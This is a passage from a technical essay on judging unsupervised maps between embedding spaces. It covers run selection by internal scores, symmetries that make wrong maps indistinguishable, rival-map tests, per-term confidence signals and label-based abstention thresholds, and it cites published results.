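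This becomes a serious problem when nearly all the runs fail. In an invented example, right maps score 0.60, while wrong maps average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 12 wrong runs, the chance that at least one beats 0.60 is about 0.5 percent. With 494 wrong runs, the number for English and Arabic, it is about 19 percent. If none of 500 runs is right, the highest-scoring run will average about 0.59. A passing score that works for a dozen runs is therefore too lenient for several hundred.

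Selection can still be worthwhile with a noisy score. If score and accuracy both follow a normal distribution across runs, the chosen run beats a random one by an expected

r × s × m,

where r is the correlation between score and accuracy, s is the standard deviation of accuracy and m is the multiple of σ given above (1.7 for 15 runs). With r at 0.5 and s at 5 percentage points, selecting from 15 runs gains about 4 points, half of what a perfect score would gain. The formula suits small differences among successful runs. It doesn't suit a mixture of successes and failures, where what matters is whether the two groups overlap.

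Everything therefore depends on r, which can differ within a single run, between runs on the same pair of spaces, and across pairs. Most of the published evidence is about word vectors and dates from before 2021.

### Within a single run

Conneau and colleagues plotted the mean cosine criterion and translation accuracy over one training run, in which the criterion selected the map from epoch 10. They describe the two curves as well correlated, and they found the criterion better correlated with accuracy than the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one cloud of vectors into the other. They don't give a coefficient for either claim. The Wasserstein distance may do worse because it counts the movement of every vector, including those of words with no counterpart.

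A score can easily correlate with accuracy within a run, because both tend to rise during training. The epoch number would also correlate with accuracy for much of a successful run. The accuracy lost by stopping where the score peaks, instead of where accuracy peaks, is a more informative measure of a stopping rule.

Oprea and colleagues' results suggest that even a large loss at this stage may not matter. They deliberately ran a poor map from the adversarial stage of training through the rest of their method. The table shows the percentage of words that each version translated correctly.

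| Direction | Selected map | Poor map | Selected map after refinement | Poor map after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 71.2 | 57.7 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| German to English | 70.7 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| English to Finnish | 28.7 | 27.0 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Finnish to English | 48.7 | 31.1 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| English to Romanian | 43.5 | 37.9 | 65.4 | 64.3 |
| Romanian to English | 48.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 73.7 |

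The final difference was never more than 1.2 points, and in two directions the poor map scored higher. The poor maps were still right for at least 27 percent of words, so refinement had many correct pairs to build on. A run that has gone entirely wrong leaves refinement with no correct pairs, so choosing the right run probably matters more than choosing the best moment within it.

Conneau and colleagues used the same criterion to choose their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. This requires comparing different runs, so a plot of one run can't show that the criterion works for this purpose. Dar's parameter α controls how far each refinement step moves towards the newest matrix, and indirectly how far the final map may depart from being orthogonal. Raising α increased the cosines without necessarily improving top-1 accuracy or mean rank. Dar presents this as an informal observation,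 but it suggests that tuning α by the mean cosine could raise the score without improving the map.

### Between runs on one pair of spaces

Hoshen and Wolf provide the best evidence that an internal score can separate successful runs from failures. They plotted the final reconstruction costs of 500 runs for each of six language pairs, and the converged runs typically formed a clearly separate peak at the low end. This gap makes it possible to identify the successful runs without a threshold from other languages. They don't report a correlation coefficient, but one would add little, because two well-separated groups produce a high coefficient even if the score can't rank the runs within either group.

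A separate peak of successful runs can appear only if some runs succeed, and a wrong solution that many runs reach could also produce a separate peak. Keeping the best of 500 runs can also fail completely, as it did for the LAB colours in Kawakita and colleagues' study.

Jha and colleagues provide a rough test for text embeddings. They trained the map from GTE to GTR with different numbers of GTE vectors, and once without the penalty that preserves dot products. The comparison only indicates how a similar internal score might behave, because the runs differ in more than their seeds and the cosines are measured against the true counterparts.

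| Training | Mean cosine to true counterpart | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 GTE vectors | 0.75 | 92% | 2.73 |
| 500,000 | 0.75 | 92% | 2.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 85% | 4.52 |
| 50,000 | 0.74 | 81% | 3.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1% | 1,462 |
| Without the dot-product penalty | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |

The cosine separates the four working maps from the two failures by a wide margin. The working maps' cosines differ by only 0.01, although their accuracies range from 81 to 92 percent. Of the two failures, the one with the slightly higher cosine has the worse ranking, no better than a random order. The mean cosine criterion would probably show a smaller gap between the groups, because looking up the nearest neighbour raises the score most for maps whose translations are wrong.

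### Across different pairs of spaces

Comparing results across pairs of embedding spaces is the hardest use of a score, and it matters most to anyone who wants to take a threshold from spaces where the truth is known. Jha and colleagues published cosines and accuracies for thirty vec2vec maps, so we can calculate how closely the two are related. The cosines are again between the translated embeddings and their true counterparts.

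| Maps compared | Number of maps | Correlation between cosine and top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Between text models | 20 | 0.41 |
| To or from CLIP | 10 | 0.39 |
| Both groups together | 30 | 0.74 |
| From text models into Granite | 4 | 1.00 |
| From text models into GTR | 4 | 0.93 |
| From text models into GTE | 4 | 0.92 |
| From text models into E5 | 4 | 0.90 |
| From text models into Stella | 4 | 0.45 |

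Most of the 0.74 correlation comes from the difference between the two groups. Maps between text models average a cosine of 0.83 and an accuracy of 96 percent, while those involving CLIP average 0.72 and 24 percent. The lower accuracy with CLIP was predictable without the score, because CLIP was trained on images as well as text. Within each group, where the score would have to add new information, the correlation is only about 0.4.

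The scores follow accuracy much more closely when the maps share a target model. Each target space has its own typical cosines, partly because of the shared mean, and fixing the target removes that difference. Stella is the exception, but all four maps into it are at least 98 percent accurate, so their accuracy barely varies. Four maps are very few for a correlation, but the pattern suggests that a threshold from other maps into the same model would be safer than one from unrelated models.

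A similar calculation for Dar's twenty maps gives a correlation of 0.73 between centred cosine and top-1 accuracy. With these maps, the nearest neighbour is the true counterpart at least 96 percent of the time, so the cosines are almost what the mean cosine criterion would give for the same texts. They are therefore closer to a test of an internal score than the vec2vec figures are. But every map in the set is good, so the result can't show whether a bad one would have scored lower.

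### Faults in the measure of accuracy

All these comparisons rely on the measured accuracy being correct. For words, it comes from a bilingual dictionary. Conneau and colleagues complain that most available dictionaries came from online tools such as Google Translate and ignore words with several meanings. A good translation can then be counted as wrong because the dictionary lists another. Other dictionaries, taken from the phrase tables of translation systems, were very noisy. Conneau and colleagues built new ones for this reason.

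Such faults in the dictionaries do limited harm when comparing runs on a single pair of languages. If 5 percent of the entries are wrong, every good map loses about 5 points and the ranking of the maps stays much the same. The faults differ across languages, so a score may seem to follow accuracy poorly when part of the variation in measured accuracy comes from the dictionaries.

English and Japanese are a likely example. In Hoshen and Wolf's tables, a supervised map, fitted on known pairs, translated 1.7 percent of words correctly from English and 0.0 percent from Japanese. An adversarial map trained without pairs translated 3.6 percent correctly from Japanese. The supervised map should not do worse, so the fault probably lies in the vectors or the dictionary. A high internal score for the supervised map might have been correct.

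The size of the test also limits what one can conclude. The standard dictionaries contain 1,500 test words per direction, so an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1 point. Two runs whose accuracies differ by less than a point may be equally good, so a score that ranks them in the opposite order isn't necessarily wrong. Comparing the runs word by word on the same test reduces this uncertainty, because words that both runs get right or both get wrong cancel out.

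In experiments on text embeddings, the experimenter embeds the same text with both models, and so knows which vectors correspond without needing a dictionary. Top-1 accuracy can still be too strict, since it counts a near-duplicate of the right text as an error. In a collection with many similar documents, low accuracy may come from confusing texts that a user would treat as interchangeable.

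## Errors that no internal score can detect

Some wrong maps score exactly as well as the right one, and neither more data nor more runs will distinguish them. They arise from symmetries, where terms can be swapped without changing the overall shape of the space. In general, such a symmetry is a nontrivial measure-preserving automorphism, a rearrangement that moves some vectors but leaves their distribution unchanged.

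*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The function m(x) = 2μ − x reflects every value of a normally distributed quantity about its mean μ. This moves individual values but leaves their distribution the same, so someone who saw only the unlabelled values before and after could not tell that anything had changed.

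### Why the wrong map passes

Let g be the correct map from A's space to B's, and let m be a measure-preserving automorphism of A's space. The map that applies m first and then g is wrong, but it passes the same tests as g:

1. Since m leaves the distribution of A's vectors unchanged, g receives the same cloud of vectors as before.
2. g carries that cloud onto B's, so the outputs of g(m(x)) have the same distribution as those of g(x).
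3. Both m and g have inverses. Undoing g and then m returns every vector to its starting point, so the round trip is perfect.
4. m moves some of the terms, and g never sends two different vectors to the same place. For each term that m moves, g(m(x)) differs from g(x), so its translation is wrong.

No discriminator, however powerful, can tell the outputs of the two maps apart. The mean cosine criterion over the whole vocabulary is also the same for both, because it depends only on the positions of the translated vectors. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, make the same argument about round trips and point out that the ambiguity would remain even if one knew both distributions completely.

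Moriakov and colleagues also prove the converse, that any two maps with a perfect CycleGAN loss differ by exactly one rearrangement of this kind. There is therefore one wrong map with a perfect loss for every measure-preserving automorphism. For maps that fit imperfectly, they show that if undoing m stretches distances by a factor of at most C, inserting m multiplies the loss by at most C or 1, whichever is larger. A rotation or reflection has C = 1, so it cannot raise the loss.

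Such rearrangements are easy to find. If every term in a list counts once, any reordering passes both the distribution test and the round trip, and de Bézenac and colleagues note that the same is true of every pairing of two discrete sets. Most reorderings of a long list are too jagged for a neural network to learn, but Moriakov and colleagues show that smooth ones exist. If an invertible network can generate the data from normally distributed noise, every rotation of the noise produces a smooth rearrangement of the data. Their digit-swapping network shows that training can produce a harmful one.

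### Four terms spaced evenly

Suppose A and B both place *buy*, *sell*, *ship* and *refund* at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on the unit circle. Four rotations and four reflections map this square of points onto itself.

| Map | *buy* becomes | *sell* becomes | *ship* becomes | *refund* becomes | Terms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | buy | sell | ship | refund | 4 |
| Rotate by 90° | sell | ship | refund | buy | 0 |
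| Rotate by 180° | ship | refund | buy | sell | 0 |
| Rotate by 270° | refund | buy | sell | ship | 0 |
| θ to −θ | buy | refund | ship | sell | 2 |
| θ to 90° − θ | sell | buy | refund | ship | 0 |
| θ to 180° − θ | ship | sell | buy | refund | 2 |
| θ to 270° − θ | refund | ship | sell | buy | 0 |

All eight maps have a mean cosine of 1, full coverage, a cycle loss of 0 and a structural mismatch of 0 degrees, but seven of them are wrong. A map chosen at random gets an average of one term out of four correct, which is no better than pairing the terms at random.

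If repeated runs settled on different maps, they would reveal the problem but not which map is right.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers tests that depend only on the two clouds and on whether the map has an inverse, but not scores that also restrict the map. A flexible network could fit any of the 24 pairings of the four terms perfectly. Requiring the map to preserve distances rejects 16 of the 23 wrong pairings, and each of those 16 has a mean mismatch of 60 degrees. The other seven are the wrong maps in the table.

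If g and the combined map are both orthogonal, m must be orthogonal too, so an exact tie requires a rotation or reflection that maps the whole set of A's terms onto itself. Real vocabularies rarely have such a symmetry, and moving a single term is usually enough to break it.

Even when the symmetry is broken, the right map may not score best. Two models never agree perfectly, so the right map has errors too. An internal score can reliably identify it only if its advantage over the best wrong map is larger than this noise.

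For instance, suppose A places *buy*, *sell*, *ship* and *refund* at 0, 80, 180 and 270 degrees. The reflection that sends θ to −θ leaves *buy* and *ship* in place, but moves *sell* to 10 degrees from where *refund* was, and *refund* to 10 degrees from where *sell* was. If B's vectors match A's exactly, the correct map has a mean cosine of 1 and the reflection has 0.992. But if B places *sell* at 86 degrees and *refund* at 276, the correct map misses both by 6 degrees, while the reflection puts each 4 degrees from the wrong term. The reflection then has the higher mean cosine.

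| Map | Mean cosine | Mean structural mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Right map | 0.997 | 4.0° |
| Reflection that swaps *sell* and *refund* | 0.999 | 2.7° |

The wrong map now does better than the true one on both scores, even though neither space is exactly symmetric. Something similar may have happened in the image-matching tests by Schnaus and colleagues, where a wrong pairing sometimes fitted the distances better than the true one.

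### Why simple maps are often right

It is surprising that training ever finds the correct map, since so many wrong ones can fit. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) propose in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* that the correct map is usually close to the simplest map that fits. They measure a function's complexity by the number of layers in the shallowest neural network that can compute it.

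Galanti and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly along a line segment, which a network has to map onto a parallel segment. Infinitely many functions shuffle the points while keeping them evenly spread. A network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of these functions, one that keeps the points in order and one that reverses them. Restricting the mapping to such a simple network therefore rules out the arbitrary shuffles but not the reversal. They see the same ambiguity in an image translation system that sometimes turned cars to face the opposite way.

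They also prove that the number of distinct minimal-complexity maps that fit is no greater than the number of distribution-preserving rearrangements of either space, counting rearrangements with up to twice that complexity. The proof assumes that a network's behaviour determines its weights, apart from trivial changes. Whether this holds for deep networks is still an open question.

Galanti and colleagues expect such rearrangements to be rare in real data. To look for them, they trained networks to map a collection of images to itself and rewarded any change. Small networks left the images as they were, and larger ones changed the background colour. The largest learned other maps, but these failed the round trip. The digit experiment by Moriakov and colleagues had the opposite result, so the rarity of these rearrangements probably depends on the data. Ten separate classes of digit can be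 swapped in more ways than a continuous range of faces can.

The same paper gives a reason for caution when choosing a map by how well it fits. Galanti and colleagues trained networks of different depths to change one feature of a photographed face. They measured the discrepancy between the outputs and real images of the target kind, which requires no pairs. They also used a face-recognition network to check roughly whether each translated face still showed the same person as the original.

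| Layers | Men to women: discrepancy | Men to women: similarity to original | Removing glasses: discrepancy | Removing glasses: similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 | 0.159 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

When translating men's faces to women's, increasing the network from six layers to eight cut the discrepancy by more than half, but the similarity fell from 0.269 to 0.103. Someone choosing by discrepancy alone would have picked the eight-layer network, which produced convincing faces of the wrong people. Similarity was highest with four layers, but only because the network often failed to make the change at all.

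Simplicity is a good reason to prefer an orthogonal map to a deep network, but it doesn't distinguish one orthogonal map from another. The right map and the seven wrong ones in the table are equally simple, because none of them needs a hidden layer.

A stricter rule can leave only one map, but that map may still be wrong. De Bézenac and colleagues define a cost for moving each item to its translation and look for the map with the lowest total. They show that exactly one such map exists for continuous distributions and a wide range of costs. In their test with 0s and 1s, squared distance gave the same result as CycleGAN, a map that changed the digit and kept its position. They had to choose a different cost to get the map that moves the digit, which gave 83.4 percent accuracy. The cost made the answer unique by adding information about what the user wanted. Unrelated embedding models share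 no coordinates in which to define such a cost.

### When theory predicts success

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies when translation without pairs can succeed. The learner has a collection of source texts and a prior, which models how plausible each possible translation is. It searches a fixed family of translators and chooses the one whose outputs are most plausible overall. The two languages don't need to cover the same subjects, which matters because, to use the paper's example, whales don't talk about smartphones.

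One of their simplified languages is a network of facts, such as which animal eats which. The source language has r concepts, which correspond to some of the n concepts in the target language. Each target concept has d links on average, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the two languages agree about the links. With m source texts, the share of wrong translations is, with at least 99 percent probability, at most a constant times

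log n / (α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n / m).

Adding texts shrinks only the square-root part. The other part exists because two concepts can occupy interchangeable positions in the network, like the corners of the square in the earlier example. It shrinks as concepts gain links, because a concept with many links is easier to tell apart from the others. Goldwasser and colleagues checked this pattern on small artificial networks with up to ten concepts in each language.

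Their other model assumes no structure in the source language. It supposes instead that both languages rule out the same random share α of texts as nonsense. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible text into nonsense, which exposes it. The error is at most a constant times

ln|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of translators in the family and |T| is roughly the number of texts in the source language. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families of translators, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

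Like Galanti and colleagues, they find that success requires a small family of maps and a rich source. Both of their bounds assume that the family contains the true translator and that the learner can find the best-scoring map, however long that takes.

The bounds are much too loose to certify a map between embeddings. As a rough comparison, suppose each of 200,000 words counts as a text and the translator is an orthogonal map in 300 dimensions, which has 44,850 free numbers. Even with only one bit per number and the most favourable α, the full version of the second bound is about 30. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

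Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent translations that stay consistent over time would be a good sign of success, but they also imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Bounding the error by disagreement

Someone who has trained a map still needs to know whether a different map would have fitted just as well. The greatest disagreement among well-fitting maps can be turned into a bound on the error. Let P be the set of all maps of the permitted kind that fit the two clouds well enough, and let R(h, h′) be the average difference between the outputs of two maps. If h₁ is the trained map and h* is the member of P closest to the true map g, the triangle inequality gives

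R(h₁, g) ≤ R(h₁, h*) + R(h*, g).

Nobody knows which map is h*, but it belongs to P, so it can't be further from h₁ than the most distant member of P is. Therefore

R(h₁, g) ≤ max R(h₁, h₂) + min R(h, g),

where h₂ and h range over P. The maximum measures how ambiguous the problem is, and the minimum measures how close any well-fitting map comes to the truth. Allowing more complex maps can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum.

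One can estimate the maximum without pairs, but not the minimum. Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, assume that the minimum is small, meaning that at least one of the simplest networks able to fit the two distributions is close to the true map.

In their 2018 paper, Galanti and colleagues concede that this argument is not rigorous. They replace the minimum with the measurable Wasserstein distance between translated and target vectors, and say that both parts of the new bound can be estimated. But the new minimum covers only maps whose rates of change are close enough to those of the true map, and one can't check that without knowing the true map. The bound also includes an unspecified constant factor, so although it may help to rank maps, it can't show that a particular map's error is below, say, 5 percent.

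### Searching for a rival map

Benaim and colleagues turned the maximum into a test with three steps:

1. Train a map G₁ in the usual way.
2. Train a rival G₂ of the same kind to fit the target distribution while differing from G₁ as much as possible. Its training minimises the discrepancy from the target distribution minus λ times R(G₁, G₂), where λ sets the weight on disagreement.
3. Use R(G₁, G₂) as the estimate of G₁'s error.

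For each dataset, they set λ once, to the largest value at which the rival still fitted well enough. If even a rival trained to disagree ends up close to G₁, a very different solution probably wouldn't fit the data well.

They tested this on five image datasets with known true pairs. The table shows how closely two measures correlated with the true error of DiscoGAN, a system similar to CycleGAN. The round-trip columns give two correlations, one for each starting direction.

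| Translation | Rival test, over training | Round-trip loss, over training | Rival test, over network depths | Round-trip loss, over network depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and outlines | 1.00 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Handbags and outlines | 1.00 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.99 | −0.26, −0.20 |
| Street photographs and labels | 0.94 | −0.26, 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.53, −0.42 |
| Building fronts and labels | 0.85 | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.66, −0.45 |
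| Aerial photographs and maps | 1.00 | 0.20, −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.07 |

Comparing networks of different depths is a harder test of a score than following a single training run. The rival test still correlated at 0.94 or above, while the round-trip loss was close to useless for shoes and handbags. But Benaim and colleagues compared only a few depths, so these correlations are less certain than those measured over training.

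The test did less well with DistanceGAN, a system that preserves distances between images. Over training, the correlation was 0.59 for street photographs and 0.48 for building fronts. Benaim and colleagues explain that the building dataset allows several equally simple translations. They also found the test ineffective in the first few epochs, before G₁ fitted the target distribution.

The test can miss errors even when the correlation is high. The bound requires the most distant rival that exists, but training finds only one that is reasonably distant. If the search misses a more distant rival, the reported disagreement is too low and the map looks safer than it is. The true map may also fit slightly worse than the wrong one, as in the example with *sell* at 86 degrees. A strict requirement on the rival's fit would then exclude the true map from the search.

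These experiments all used images, but the same search could work for embeddings. The rival map would need the same restrictions as the original, because a flexible network could nearly always fit some rearrangement. For orthogonal maps, one could start from many random rotations, refine each with a penalty for agreeing with the first map, and record each resulting map's score and the share of terms it translates differently from the first.

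In the evenly spaced example, this search would find a rival with the same score that disagrees on every term, so we would know not to trust either map. In the original shop example, it would find the reflection that swaps *buy* and *ship*, whose mean cosine is only 0.036 below the right map's. That gap is convincing only if disagreements between the two models are too small to have produced it. Estimating the size of those disagreements requires some ground-truth pairs, from these models or similar ones.

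## Judging one term at a time

A map that outperforms every alternative may still mistranslate some terms, so an agent about to act on the word *refund* needs evidence about that word. An average over the whole list barely changes when a single term is wrong. If the cosine for one term in a list of 10,000 falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the mean drops by only 0.00005.

### Signals for a single term

One can compute four signals for each source term without any ground-truth pairs:

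1. The best score is the CSLS similarity between the translated term and its best candidate.
2. The margin is the best score minus the CSLS score of the second-best candidate.
3. The mutual status records whether the term and its best candidate are mutual nearest neighbours.
4. The stability is the share of repetitions that give the same answer. A repetition can be a new run, or it can use a random part of the vocabulary to refit the map or to recompute the CSLS scores.

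The table shows how they behave in the original shop example, with the right map and two added terms. A now has *gift-wrap* at 175 degrees, which has no counterpart in B. B now has *dispatch* at 117 degrees, close to the existing *ship* at 124. The table uses CSLS with K set to 2.

| A's term | Best candidate | Cosine | CSLS score | Second candidate | Margin | Mutual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
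| buy | buy | 0.999 | 0.32 | sell | 0.65 | yes |
| sell | sell | 0.999 | 0.32 | buy | 0.64 | yes |
| ship | dispatch | 0.999 | 0.23 | ship | 0.05 | yes |
| refund | refund | 0.999 | 0.84 | ship | 2.56 | yes |
| gift-wrap | ship | 0.629 | −0.17 | refund | 0.04 | no |

The mean cosine is 0.925, but B would ship an order that A wanted gift-wrapped. The margin is tiny both for this error and for the harmless choice between *dispatch* and *ship*, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The best score can be, although CSLS scores *ship* lower than *buy* only because *ship* has two close candidates, so the plain cosine is worth recording too.

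Changing the vocabulary affects both terms. If we leave *gift-wrap* out of A's list and keep the map fixed, *ship* translates to B's *ship* instead of *dispatch*. If we leave out *refund* instead, *gift-wrap* translates to B's *refund*.

### Three verdicts

A term has a supported translation if its best candidate has a high score and clearly beats the second-best, the term and the candidate are each other's best match, and nearly every repetition gives the same answer.

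A term's translation is ambiguous between near-synonyms if the score is high but the margin is small, and the answers alternate between terms that are close together in B's own space. *Ship* and *dispatch* are 7 degrees apart there, so either will probably do. Real embeddings often place opposites close together too, because words such as "buy" and "sell" occur in similar contexts. If the term triggers an action, asking is safer than picking one.

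A term probably has no counterpart if even its best score is low and its answers switch between unrelated terms. For example, the two candidates for *gift-wrap* are 104 degrees apart. Mutual status is weaker evidence here, because a term from A with no counterpart can be the mutual neighbour of a term from B that also has none.

A small margin doesn't prove that the candidates are synonyms either. *The Construction and Evaluation of the LEAFTOP Dataset of Automatically Extracted Nouns* (2022) describes a similar measure for nouns extracted from Bible translations, the ratio of the statistical evidence for the best word to that for the runner-up. For the Greek word for a tomb, the ratio of "tomb" to the runner-up, "laid", is only 1.3, though the two aren't synonyms. The paper calls the ratio a "useful (but not sufficient)" predictor of whether a word is correct.

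All four signals also depend on the map being right overall. A wrong map can still produce close, mutual matches, as the reflection that swaps *buy* and *ship* did.

### A rule for abstaining

Some target term always ranks first in a nearest-neighbour lookup, so the lookup never returns "none" and the third verdict needs a separate rule. The simplest is to abstain whenever the best score falls below a threshold.

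In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) fitted a linear map from English to Spanish on the translations of 5,000 words. They left a word untranslated if the highest cosine between its mapped vector and any Spanish word's vector was below a threshold. Subtracting their results at one threshold from those at the next gives the approximate accuracy in each band of scores.

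| Highest cosine | Share of test words | Translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 14% | about 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 24% | about 32% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 37% | about 68% |
| 0.7 or more | 17% | 78% |

The remaining words were missing from the vocabularies. The score clearly helps identify correct translations, but a threshold of 0.7 raises accuracy only from 53 to 78 percent and leaves just 17 percent of the words translated. Some of the remaining errors are synonyms that Mikolov and colleagues counted as mistakes.

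### Words that the other language lacks

A low score could mean that the map has misplaced a term or that the term has no counterpart. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested how well CSLS scores identify words with no counterpart. They define a lexical gap as a concept that has a word in one language but no single-word equivalent in the other. They tested emotion adjectives, using 19 Korean gap words and 209 Korean words with a known English translation, and 27 English gap words and 235 English words with a known Korean translation.

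The researchers took embeddings from language models trained on both languages and kept the ten combinations of model and embedding type that best separated true translations from mismatched pairs. They transformed each in four ways, with or without a Procrustes map and with or without a reduction to 256 dimensions. Repeating this over 100 random splits of the non-gap words gave 4,000 embedding spaces for each source language. In every space, they computed the CSLS score between each gap or held-out word and its nearest neighbour in the other language.

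Gap words tended to score lower than non-gap words in 94 percent of the spaces for Korean and 97 percent for English. This is a weak test, because a space passes if a random gap word scores below a random non-gap word more than half the time. That probability, called the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Jung and colleagues then trained a classifier on each word's median scores over the random splits, using the 20 configurations without a Procrustes map. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English, so it rated a word with a translation as more likely to be a gap than a real gap word in about one comparison in five for Korean and one in four for English.

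At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. Jung and colleagues describe its precision, the share of flagged words that really are gaps, as moderate. The AUC limits how high that precision can be. Every gap word above the threshold outranks every non-gap word below it, so a classifier that caught nearly all the gaps and flagged few other words would have an AUC close to 1. The actual AUCs, 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English, mean that it also flagged at least 30 Korean and at least 49 English non-gap words. At most 38 percent of the flagged Korean words and 35 percent of the flagged English words were therefore real gaps. That is good enough to give bilingual experts a shorter list to check, as Jung and colleagues propose, but an agent that abstained on every flagged word would reject many good translations.

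The Korean gap word that the classifier missed can mean "be enraged" or "be in one's glory", and only one of these senses lacks an English equivalent. Because the word has a single vector, the classifier can't classify the two senses differently. The English word it missed was the compound "lovesick".

The nearest neighbour was the correct translation for only 16 to 42 percent of held-out words, depending on the transformation. A low score can therefore indicate a missing counterpart even when the lookup often fails to find counterparts that exist. But both vocabularies came from the same bilingual models and so already shared a space, and missing counterparts were easiest to detect without any transformation. Separately trained models don't share a space, so results for them may be worse.

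### Why a stated error rate needs labels

A word that scores exactly 0.5, the classifier's threshold, has about an 8 percent chance of being a gap if the classifier is otherwise well calibrated. The chance isn't 50 percent because Jung and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in training, while gaps make up 8 percent of the Korean list. The same score would correspond to a different chance in a vocabulary with a different share of gaps.

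The same problem affects any threshold meant to keep errors below a stated rate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 terms score above a threshold. The error rate among them is 5 percent if 40 translations are wrong and 25 percent if 200 are wrong, and the scores could be identical in both cases. With the four evenly spaced terms, the right map and a rotation by 90 degrees give every term the same score, so any threshold accepts all the translations from both maps or none of them. If it accepts them, the error rate is 0 percent for the right map and 100 percent for the rotation. No rule that uses only the scores can guarantee an error rate of 5 percent or less for both maps unless it always abstains.

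Statistical methods for false-discovery control limit the share of errors among accepted results, but they require the distribution of scores for wrong answers. The scores of second-best candidates are an imperfect substitute. Most of these candidates are wrong, but some are near-synonyms or even the right answer. Terms with no counterpart may also lie in unusual parts of the space, where wrong answers could score differently. Checking whether the substitute is realistic again requires labelled terms.

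Labels are less important when no map between the datasets is needed. *Matching Map Recovery with an Unknown Number of Outliers* (2022) estimates how many items in two datasets have a counterpart without using any labels. In tests on pancreatic cells measured with two technologies, the estimate was very close, though usually slightly too low. Both datasets described the cells by the same 2,808 RNAs, so their coordinates already matched. The method estimates the number of matches but doesn't show which proposed matches are correct.

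Researchers who match items between embedding spaces generally use labels to decide when to leave an item unmatched. *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax* (2019) looks for translated sentences in two collections that only partly overlap, and sets its cosine threshold on a training set with known pairs. *Manifold Matching* (2011) matches English and French Wikipedia articles, and uses held-out matched pairs to find the distance threshold that would wrongly reject a given share of true matches.

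*Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment* (Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang, 2021) gives an idea of how much labels can help. Its method finds likely translations of sentences and extracts word pairs from them. Without labels, the method returns one translation per word. With a list of known word pairs, it learns to filter the candidates and tunes an acceptance threshold and the number of translations allowed per word. This raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and the share of correct pairs found, from 64.8 to 72.4 over twelve language pairs. The remaining errors are uncertain, because Shi and colleagues checked by hand and found that most of the apparent false positives were due to gaps in the reference dictionary.

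Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, pose the same problem when an entity in one graph is missing from the other. Sun, Chen and Hu (2021), in *Knowing the No-match*, built a system that can decline to match an entity, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours. Wizwand's *Dangling Detection on DBP ZH-EN 2.0*, a third-party table of results, lists a precision of 81.1 percent and a recall of 72.8 percent for background ranking, one of their techniques, on a Chinese-English test. At those rates, about one in five entities flagged as missing has a counterpart, and more than a quarter of the missing ones go undetected. *Investigating Graph Structure Information for Entity Alignment with Dangling Cases* (2023) criticises earlier detectors for relying heavily on labelled examples of missing entities or on pre-trained language models. *Lambda* (2024) needs no labels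 for the missing entities but still starts from known matching pairs.

A threshold tuned in one setting can perform badly in another. *A Generalized Constraint Approach to Bilingual Dictionary Induction for Low-Resource Language Families* (2020) tunes thresholds on two-thirds of its labelled words and tests them on the rest. For one version of the method, precision was 79 to 93 percent for Minangkabau, Indonesian and Malay, but only 47 to 49 percent for German, English and Dutch. Within the first group of languages, the best threshold ranged from 1.35 to 4.79. The method doesn't use embeddings, but the results across model pairs showed that cosine thresholds have the same problem.

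### How far a small labelled set goes

A few terms known to have no counterpart are enough to limit the rate of false acceptances. Suppose we have m such terms and accept a translation only if it scores higher than all of them. A new term without a counterpart, if it comes from the same population, is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking of all m + 1 terms, so it passes with probability at most 1/(m + 1). Nineteen labelled terms, the number of Korean gap words, would limit the rate to 5 percent. Because the highest score among the labelled terms sets the threshold, a single odd case, such as a word with two senses, can raise it enough to reject many good translations.

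The guarantee covers only terms like those in the labelled set, so labels for common terms can't be used to calibrate a threshold for rare ones. Mikolov and colleagues found the right translation among the top five candidates for 75 percent of words at frequency ranks 5,000 to 6,000, but for only about 60 percent at ranks 15,000 to 19,000.

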